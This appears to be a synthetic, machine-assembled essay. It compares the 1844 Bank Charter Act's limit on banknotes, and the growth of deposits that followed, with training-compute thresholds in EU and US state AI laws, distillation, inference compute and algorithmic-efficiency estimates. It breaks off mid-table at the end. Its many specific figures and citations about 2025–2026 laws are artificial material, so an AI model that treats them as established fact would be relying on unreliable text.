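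The early figures are the least reliable. An estimate for 1847 by a Mr Wilson, which Easton also reports, put deposits at £200 million to £250 million, about three times Cameron's figure for 1844. Deposits cannot have tripled in three years. At the four London joint-stock banks for which Easton gives figures in both years, they rose by 41 per cent between 1844 and 1849. Deposits far outgrew notes on either estimate, growing about fourfold by 1891 if Wilson was nearer the truth and more than ninefold if Cameron was right.

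Collins (1983), in *Long-term Growth of the English Banking Sector and Money Stock, 1844-80*, used bank archives to make new estimates of what commercial banks in England and Wales owed to the public. Thomas explains that the method is to sort banks into classes by location and size of branch network, calculate the average business per branch from surviving balance sheets, and multiply by the number of branches in each class. If the surviving balance sheets covered ten branches of one class, with average deposits of £50,000 each, and the class had 200 branches, its estimated deposits would be £10 million. Thomas calls the results for these decades much more tentative than those for later ones, because so few balance sheets survive.

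The best-known later series is also misleading, because it overstates growth. *The Economist* began publishing the balance sheets of British banks in 1877. Thomas reports an estimate that its figures covered 79 per cent of UK deposits in 1880 and 98 per cent in 1910, as more banks chose to report. This wider coverage alone would have raised the total by 24 per cent.

Figures for individual banks are more reliable, though they cover less. Easton lists the deposits and current accounts of London joint-stock banks, which grew from £8.0 million at five banks in 1844 to £88.6 million at nine banks in 1874. Five of the nine were not in the 1844 list, but the total for the four banks listed in both years still grew from £7.8 million to £80.2 million. The list leaves out London's private bankers and most of the country banks. Some of the growth also came from mergers and from customers moving their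 accounts, which added nothing to the national total.

The circulation of notes grew very little. Crump, in *The English Manual Of Banking*, gives the average circulation of Bank of England notes as £20.3 million in 1844 and £21.3 million in 1860. Hirst and Palgrave put the whole country's notes at £44.7 million in 1903, 15 per cent more than in 1844. By then many of these notes no longer passed from hand to hand because, as Withers and Palgrave observe, other banks held Bank of England notes in their tills as a reserve.

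For the years after 1891, the value of cheques and bills cleared through the London Clearing House is a rough guide to how much people used their deposits. Hirst and Palgrave record £3.4 billion for 1868, £6.8 billion for 1891 and £12.1 billion for 1908. These sums include payments for shares as well as goods, and exclude cheques between customers of the same bank. The Bank of England's *Notes and Coin in Circulation in the United Kingdom* shows that notes and coin together also grew, from £75 million in 1844 to £133 million in 1891 and £197 million in 1913. Most of that increase was coin, since notes changed so little.

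### Growth before and after 1844

If the Act had driven people into deposits, deposits should have grown faster soon after 1844. The London and Westminster Bank, founded in 1834, has the longest record for testing this. The rates below are calculated from Easton's figures.

| Period | Deposits at start and end (£ million) | Average increase per year (£) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
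| 1835 to 1840 | 0.27 to 1.36 | 219,000 | 39% |
| 1840 to 1844 | 1.36 to 2.70 | 334,000 | 19% |
| 1844 to 1849 | 2.70 to 3.68 | 197,000 | 6% |
| 1849 to 1854 | 3.68 to 7.18 | 699,000 | 14% |
| 1854 to 1859 | 7.18 to 11.1 | 788,000 | 9% |
| 1859 to 1874 | 11.1 to 30.0 | 1,260,000 | 7% |

Deposit growth slowed after the Act, both in percentage terms and in pounds per year. This does not prove that the Act had no effect, because young banks start from almost nothing and so grow quickly in percentage terms, and the crisis of 1847 held back growth in the first years under the Act. But the figures show no sudden move into deposits.

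Deposits surged between 1849 and 1854, when gold from California and Australia was reaching Britain. Notes and coin together rose by 35 per cent, from £66 million to £89 million, while deposits at the four London banks more than doubled. A shortage of Bank of England notes cannot explain the growth in deposits. In 1852 the Bank's note issue averaged £34.1 million, according to Hirst and Palgrave, but Crump's figure for notes in circulation is only £21.9 million. The other notes, worth about £12 million, were in the Banking Department. Anyone with a deposit or gold could have exchanged either for notes, but the public chose to hold more coin and deposits.

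The habit of using paper and bank credit was also much older than the Act. Gent (2016), in *Abundance and Scarcity*, describes how the English still thought of money as coin in 1792 but within a generation paid mainly with paper. Deposits grew as well, partly because of taxation. Pressnell (1953), in *Public Monies and the Development of English Banking*, found that taxes passed through private hands on their way to the government, and that holding this money as deposits helped country banks expand. He counts about 120 country banks in 1784 and about 300 by the early 1790s.

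London's private bankers provide the clearest evidence that deposits grew independently of the limit on notes. The old law protecting the Bank of England barred only companies and partnerships of more than six people from issuing notes, so these bankers, as smaller partnerships, could still issue them. Withers and Palgrave report that by 1833 they had nevertheless chosen deposits and cheques, which they found more convenient for themselves and their customers.

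The joint-stock banks had no such choice, because the Bank of England's privilege stopped them from issuing notes in London. When they opened there from the 1830s, they had to build their business on deposits. This earlier restriction had already shaped the growth in deposits that the Act is usually said to have caused. So comparing the years before and after 1844 can test the effect of the Act, but it cannot show how deposits would have grown if every bank had always been free to issue notes.

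### The other causes of growth

New joint-stock banks in London gave depositors more places to put their money, and most were founded before the Act. Of the 118 joint-stock banks in Easton's list of formation dates, which runs from 1826 to 1874, 72 began before 1841 and only four between 1841 and 1860. Another 26 began from 1861 to 1865, after Parliament allowed banks in 1858 to limit their shareholders' liability.

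Branches probably contributed more to the growth of deposits than new banks did. The number of joint-stock banks fell from 106 in 1844 to 99 in 1894, but their offices increased from 604 to 2,676, so many more people had a bank within reach. In London, deposits grew most at the London and County Bank, the only one of the original group that also operated in the provinces. Its deposits rose sixteenfold between 1844 and 1874, compared with sevenfold at the London Joint-Stock Bank. A branch network also lets a bank settle payments between distant customers in its own books.

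Clearing made cheques more useful, but it cannot explain why deposits began to grow. Easton notes that the private bankers refused to admit the new joint-stock banks to the Clearing House, and that the Bank of England would not open accounts for them. The London and Westminster's deposits still increased fivefold in its first years. Clearing probably mattered more after 1858, when the Clearing House began to handle country cheques and shopkeepers had less reason to refuse a cheque from another town.

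Britain was also becoming richer. Hirst and Palgrave's tables show that taxed income from businesses and professions rose from £161 million in the year to April 1868 to £307 million in the year to April 1891, and that the total value of foreign trade doubled between 1868 and 1908. Larger incomes and more trade would have increased the demand for every form of money. They explain part of the increase in deposits, measured in pounds, but cannot explain why deposits grew so much faster than notes.

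The loss of country banks' notes contributed less to the growth of deposits. Most of these banks lost the right to issue notes when they merged with banks that had London offices, which were not allowed to issue them. By 1910 the Bank of England had increased its fiduciary issue from £14 million to £18.45 million under the two-thirds rule, which implies that about £6.7 million of country notes had lapsed. Even if former noteholders had deposited all of this, it would have made up about 1 per cent of the rise in deposits between 1844 and 1891. The mergers do suggest that bankers valued a larger deposit business more than the right to issue notes.

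### How much the Act added

The Act still gave bankers a reason to prefer deposits. The metal behind each additional Bank of England note earned no interest, and no country bank could exceed its limit, but an additional deposit could fund an interest-earning loan. Any banker who wanted to grow after 1844 therefore had to attract deposits. Growing through deposits was avoidance in the sense used earlier, although no banker needed to intend to get around the law.

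A rough calculation suggests how large the effect could have been. If notes had grown as fast as notes and coin together, there would have been about £69 million of notes in 1891, about £28 million more than the actual total. Deposits grew by about £680 million from Cameron's starting figure. If deposits replaced the missing notes pound for pound, that £28 million would account for about 4 per cent of the increase.

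That estimate may be too low, because the Act could also have held back the combined growth of notes and coin. If notes would have quadrupled without the Act, the missing notes would come to about £115 million, or 17 per cent of the rise in deposits. The share would be 23 per cent if we start from Newmarch's figure of £260 million instead of Cameron's. Even under this generous assumption, more than three-quarters of the growth in deposits was independent of the Act.

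The Act could have had more influence than this arithmetic allows, because it may have changed people's habits. A banker who opened a branch because he could not issue notes also taught people in the town to use cheques, and each person who accepted them made them more useful to everyone else. Withers and Palgrave seem about right that the Act "quickened" a change already under way. They add that cheques were already displacing notes by 1844.

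A comparison with Scotland fits the view that a long history of large banks with many branches did more to increase deposits than the limit on notes did. Scottish banks had competed as joint-stock companies since 1727, about a century earlier than England's. Dividing Dun's estimates for 1876 by population gives about £30 of deposits a head in Scotland and £20 in England and Wales, or £26 if the Bank of England and the discount houses are included. The comparison is imperfect because an Act of 1845 restricted Scottish notes too.

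### Whether leaving out deposits defeated the Act

Mises thought the Act was at least partly responsible for the growth of deposits. In his view, the Currency School's most serious error was failing to see that notes and deposits are essentially alike, since a bank can issue both in excess of the coin it holds. The Act stopped this excess from growing as notes, so it grew as deposits instead. He added that the school's supporters could keep their main theory and correct it by applying to deposits what they had said about notes.

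Mises thought the omission was a mistake, but he also called it a "safety valve". Trade grew enormously after 1844, and he thought that a law tying all means of payment to gold could not have coped with the demand for money. Withers and Palgrave likewise write that the law made the note issue entirely inelastic but did not restrict the cheque currency at all, and they count the resulting flexibility as a great advantage of English banking. On this reading, the Act lasted as long as it did because it did not limit deposits, the part of the money supply that had to grow.

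Mises went further than the evidence supports when he wrote that the importance of deposits in Britain and America was undeniably the result of such laws. He gave no figures, and his description of English deposit banking as relatively undeveloped when the theory behind the Act took shape is hard to reconcile with its growth in the 1830s. He was more careful about substitution. He observed that notes were better than cheques for small and medium payments, so a limit on notes must have somewhat reduced the total of notes and deposits where a cheque would not do. A worker paid in notes or coin, for example, could not simply ask for a deposit instead.

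Another objection is that many deposits were not money. A customer could write cheques on a current account, but someone who left £200 with a bank to earn interest, perhaps having to give notice before withdrawing it, was saving. Most Victorian totals combine the two. Higonnet (1957), in *Bank Deposits in the United Kingdom, 1870–1914*, treats the distinction as one of the difficulties with the usual statistics. Deposits at savings banks, which served mainly working people and invested largely in government debt, are easier to exclude. They grew from £24 million in 1841 to £114 million in 1891, and the table above leaves them out of the 1891 figure.

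Even if many deposits were savings, people still had far more in spendable deposits than in notes. If only half of the £761 million in 1891 was in current accounts, they had more than £9 of spendable deposits for every £1 of notes, and if only a quarter was, they had almost £5. The growth rate of spendable deposits is less certain, because savings may have become a larger share of the total over time. But clearings rose three and a half times between 1868 and 1908, which suggests that savings did not account for most of the growth, since unspent deposits produce no cheques.

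Despite this objection, savings also mattered for Peel's purpose. He wanted to prevent banks from adding to spending and prices while gold was leaving the country, and a loan could add to both whatever was later done with the money by whoever was paid with it. In the earlier example, the merchant borrowed £1,000 and spent it at the mill. If the mill owner had then moved the money into a savings account, it would no longer have been a means of payment, but the merchant's purchase would already have added to the demand for cloth.

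## What compute thresholds count, what they omit and what they trigger

AI laws that count training compute use it to trigger duties, whereas the Act of 1844 capped banknotes. In the European Union and California, a developer may train a model with as much computation as it can afford, but above a set number of operations it must take steps such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. These laws count the computation used to train and refine a model, but not what the finished model uses to answer questions. They differ in how they treat models that learned from an earlier model or were built from one.

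### The European threshold

Much of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, concerns particular uses of AI, such as in hiring. Training compute matters in the chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a network of one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the class if its abilities are narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech that can do little else.

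Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses a systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. The provider may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

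The threshold applies regardless of the provider's revenue. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and the Commission's full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under a recital, or explanatory passage, this includes all work meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and synthetic data is training material that a model has written. The recital does not name reinforcement learning, but the general description fits it.

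### The American thresholds

California was the first American state to pass such a law. Its governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data.

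Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One example is a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

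Companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have further duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that uses investors' money to fund a run of 10^26 FLOP only has to file the short report, report incidents and make honest statements.

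New York adopted the same definition and revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and share the cost of the office that supervises them.

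Illinois followed in July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, and adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

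An earlier federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, used the same number. Its compute threshold was the first to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The order required companies to tell the government about models above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, describe how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

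| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What the count names | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | $500 million for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
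| Illinois Act | Closely follows California and New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Closely follows California and New York | $500 million for most duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Computing power used in training | None |

Congress has three further proposals before it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would vary developers' duties according to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised version with the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The comparison focuses on who would test a model and who could stop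 its release, and gives no compute figure for any of the bills.

### What a developer gains by staying below

Under the 1844 Act, a country bank that exceeded its limit by £1,000 forfeited £1,000. A developer that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^25 pays no penalty for the extra compute, but it may have to file more reports. New York comes closest to a prohibition, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Once the developer has filed the statement and paid its share of the costs, however, it can train a model of any size.

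California's basic duties give a developer little reason to stay below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. A company prepared to spend that much is unlikely to accept a weaker model just to avoid publishing its release date and intended uses. The incentive is probably stronger in Europe, where developers have the heavier burden of evaluating a model, reducing its risks and answering to a regulator that can impose large fines.

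If a large company in California keeps one model below 10^26, the reporting rules do not apply to that model, but the company still has duties for its others. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than this amount, so leading companies do release models below the threshold. This does not show that they are avoiding the rules, because getting the same ability from less computation saves money whether or not a law exists.

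Mild duties give developers less reason to avoid them, but they also give less protection. Heim and Koessler suggest handling this trade-off by attaching light, provisional requirements to a crude measure and keeping more burdensome ones for measures that track risk more closely. If a legislature attached a long licensing process to 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would work more like a ceiling, and developers would have a much stronger reason to stay under it.

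The number of companies above a fixed threshold also changes as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026 and about $17.5 million in 2028. More companies could then afford to train models above the threshold. The American revenue tests exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, but the European threshold has no such test.

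### Proposals for a true ceiling

Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let a US federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the center could cap it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

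Some proposals for international agreements would build the limit into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine registers of chips, licences to use them, and a cap at which the hardware would automatically stop. Belfield's proposal includes an International AI Agency modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

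An automatic cap requires a meter that the chip's owner cannot alter. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari cites reviewers who found no working prototype, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms. It would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to include them.

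A ceiling of this kind would differ from the present thresholds in both what it counted and what it forbade. A meter on a chip records operations whether the chip is training a model or running one, so it could include computation that the laws now leave out. But officials would have to add up readings from many thousands of chips to get one model's total, and the meter would not record whether a better algorithm had made each operation more productive. A ceiling would also make better algorithms more valuable to anyone who had reached it, as the 1844 limit made deposits more valuable to bankers.

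### The case for compute as a first filter

The strongest practical argument for counting compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a standard network, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training text. A network of 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations.

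6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This falls just below the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the company would know months ahead that it had to notify the Commission. Heim and Koessler point out that knowing the total in advance also allows precautions during training. A company can secure its computers before the model exists, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late to prevent the theft of a partly trained one.

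Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold keeps the burden on companies that can afford it, because large training runs are expensive. University researchers and small firms can usually ignore a threshold of 10^26 operations. Other fields also use easily measured quantities to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level.

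Outsiders can in principle check how much compute a developer used, but present rules make little use of such checks. Ansari finds that the EU Act and the 2023 US order both relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The companies that rent out chips already keep some of the necessary records, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to distinguish AI training from other work, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to disguise the work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer spreads one run across several providers. Parliament had an easier task in 1844, because every banknote was a printed object that its issuer had to record.

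### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Training compute also leaves out the ways people can improve a model's results after training.

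Heim and Koessler concede much of this. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though the trend sometimes reversed at still larger sizes. An ability can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who had seen only the smaller versions could not have known to set a threshold there.

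Specialised models are a further difficulty. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for tasks such as predicting protein shapes generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. The 2023 order tried to address this with its lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt whether a compute threshold suits such tools, partly because so many people could afford to cross it. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies could cope with an attack.

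They reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a first filter, which does not have to measure risk accurately if a closer examination follows.

This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers spend time and money on an evaluation, and in Europe they can then contest the classification. It does much less for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never receive the closer examination. Hooker's objection is therefore most serious where capable models can fall below the threshold. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and whether a law has another way to reach those models.

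California's legislature found in SB 53 that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and may require further legislation. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

### Refining a model after pretraining

Like better algorithms, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly while adding little to its compute count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, and at most 14 per cent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

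Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 14 per cent of that amount to refine it. The total is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold. By the 2024 estimates, the model could perform as well as an unrefined one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

The gap is less alarming than it looks because nearly every important model is refined, so lawmakers who choose a number after looking at refined models have already allowed for the usual gain. For this reason Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the total each time someone adjusted a model, and expected refinement to improve models steadily, not by the equivalent of several generations of growth in compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but refinement has since become a more important source of gains. The EU and the American states include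 it in their counts, which will matter more if developers spend a larger share of their computation on it. But counting those operations does not capture the much larger gain in capability they may produce.

### Distillation

A distilled model, or student, learns from the answers of a stronger model, its teacher. The computation used in the student's own training run understates the computation behind its abilities, because it leaves out what went into the teacher.

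Suppose a teacher model with one trillion parameters was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its answers supply 100 billion of the 5 trillion tokens used to train a student model with 30 billion parameters. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the answers takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to generate the answers and to train the teacher.

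| What the count includes | Total for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9 × 10^23 |
| The student's training and the writing of the teacher's answers | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | About 2 × 10^26 |

California's definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so on a plain reading the student model's count is 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The EU's recital also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this makes little difference here.

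The Commission's guidelines include the original model's computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and this makes a much larger difference. The guidelines treat quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, in the same way. The law firm's blog describes this as a rule for deciding whether a small model is general-purpose. If the Commission also applies it to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, the student in the example would exceed that threshold about twentyfold.

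New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, also covered some smaller models with abilities similar to those of a larger one if their computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended definition has no such clause.

It is hard to establish how much compute distillation saves. The student models mentioned earlier that learned from as few as 1,000 examples must already have been pretrained, since so few examples cannot teach a network grammar and general knowledge. A fair measurement would compare the compute used in all of the student's training, including pretraining, with the least compute needed to reach the same ability without a teacher.

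### Reusing or enlarging an earlier model

A developer can also start from an existing model by training it further, reusing part of it in a new model, or adding parameters and training the larger network. Each method keeps some of what the earlier model learned. If officials count only the new training run, they omit the computation that produced this knowledge.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, although neither company used 10^26. California's definition of a frontier model seems to include both runs, since it refers to the original run and to changes made to "a preceding foundation model". But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Read literally, these definitions could make the model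 a frontier model without making either company a frontier developer. If one company carried out both runs, the law would clearly apply.

The EU guidelines deal separately with companies that modify another provider's model, including when those companies take on a provider's duties for systemic risk. California's vetoed 2024 bill took another approach, which depended on the size of the modification. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a distinct covered model.

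Reusing an earlier model lowers the compute count by the size of the omitted training run, which is easy to calculate. How much work the reuse actually saves is less certain, because a network enlarged from a smaller one keeps only part of the benefit of the earlier training, and a poorly chosen starting model may save very little.

### Using more computation to answer a question

A finished model can often do better if it works for longer or tries several times. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if the program can be run against tests but much harder for a question such as whether a company should build a factory.

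These attempts add nothing to training compute. In the earlier example of a network with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 100 answers take 2 × 10^16. Training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 450 million times as much as the 100 answers. One user can therefore improve the results considerably with a tiny fraction of the training compute. Across all users the total becomes large, since 45 billion ordinary answers would use as much compute as training did.

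Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 if the model could make repeated attempts or reason at greater length. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement. The actual reduction must vary by task, because extra attempts help most when someone can check the answers and the model already succeeds occasionally.

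| Source of capability | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Writing synthetic training data | Included | Not mentioned |
| Distillation | Includes the original model's computation, at least in deciding whether a model is general-purpose | Not mentioned |
| Reuse or expansion of a model | Separate rules for companies that modify another provider's model | The original run appears to count, but the definition of a developer depends on its own computation |
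| Computation when people use the model | Not included | Not mentioned |

Lawmakers could not simply extend the existing count to the computation used in running a model. The EU's total covers work done before release, when nobody knows how long users will let the model run. The person using that computation may also be a customer, or a stranger who downloaded the model, while the duties fall on the company that trained it.

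## How algorithmic efficiency weakens a fixed threshold

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays where lawmakers set it, but developers can get more capability from that much compute every year. According to the most widely used estimates, the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in roughly one to two years. In 2026 Anthropic released models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP that were among the most capable then available.

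### Effective compute

Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency in one number:

E = A × C

C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If the base year is 2025 and the methods of 2026 get three times as much from each operation, then A is 3 in 2026. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 therefore has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and should produce a model about as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025.

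Let g be the factor by which A grows each year. After t years A equals g^t, so a developer who wants the same effective compute needs only E / g^t operations. The requirement has fallen by a factor f when g^t = f, which happens after

t = ln f / ln g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold fall at g = 3, this gives 2.30 / 1.10, or 2.1 years. At g = 6 it gives 2.30 / 1.79, or 1.3 years. The table applies the formula to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, using values of g that researchers have proposed.

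| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 | 1.0 years | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even in the first row, a model that would have exceeded the American threshold at the start can be trained three years later with less computation than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP falls to $2.6 million at g = 3, and to about $1 million if the computation a dollar buys also doubles every 2.1 years. With the same doubling, the cost at g = 6 is about $120,000. The Washington think tank CNAS projected a similar decline from algorithms and hardware together, roughly 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

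Algorithmic efficiency grows much faster than deposits grew relative to notes under the Bank Charter Act. On Cameron's figure for 1844, deposits per £1 of notes took 47 years to rise from £2 to £19. At g = 3, efficiency grows by the same factor in just over two years.

For simplicity, the formula uses the same A for every developer, although companies keep many of their methods secret. It also uses the same A for runs of every size, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones.

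### Estimating g from benchmark scores

A researcher could find g by comparing two equally capable models from different years. If the older one took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the newer one, a year later, took 3 × 10^24, then g is 3. But such pairs are rare, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to test both models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and four co-authors published in December 2025, gets round this with its single scale for models and benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

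score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

The method works because the tests overlap. If model P scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 20 per cent on a hard one, and model Q has taken only the hard one and scores 50 per cent, then Q is more capable and would probably do better than P on the easy test too. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

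The next step is to separate the part of this improvement that came from compute. Ho and his co-authors fitted the equation

C_m = k log F + b

in which C_m is the capability of model m (not compute, as in the formula for E), F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The number k measures how much capability extra compute adds. The number b measures how capable a model is for its compute, and so rises as methods improve.

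To find k, they needed models that differed only in compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models met this condition, each with four models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.

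Converting this rise into compute gives g. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would have to raise log F by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about six each year, and accounted for slightly more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units.

The range around this central figure is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The same calculation gives very different results depending on which LLaMA family it uses.

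| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Estimate of g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
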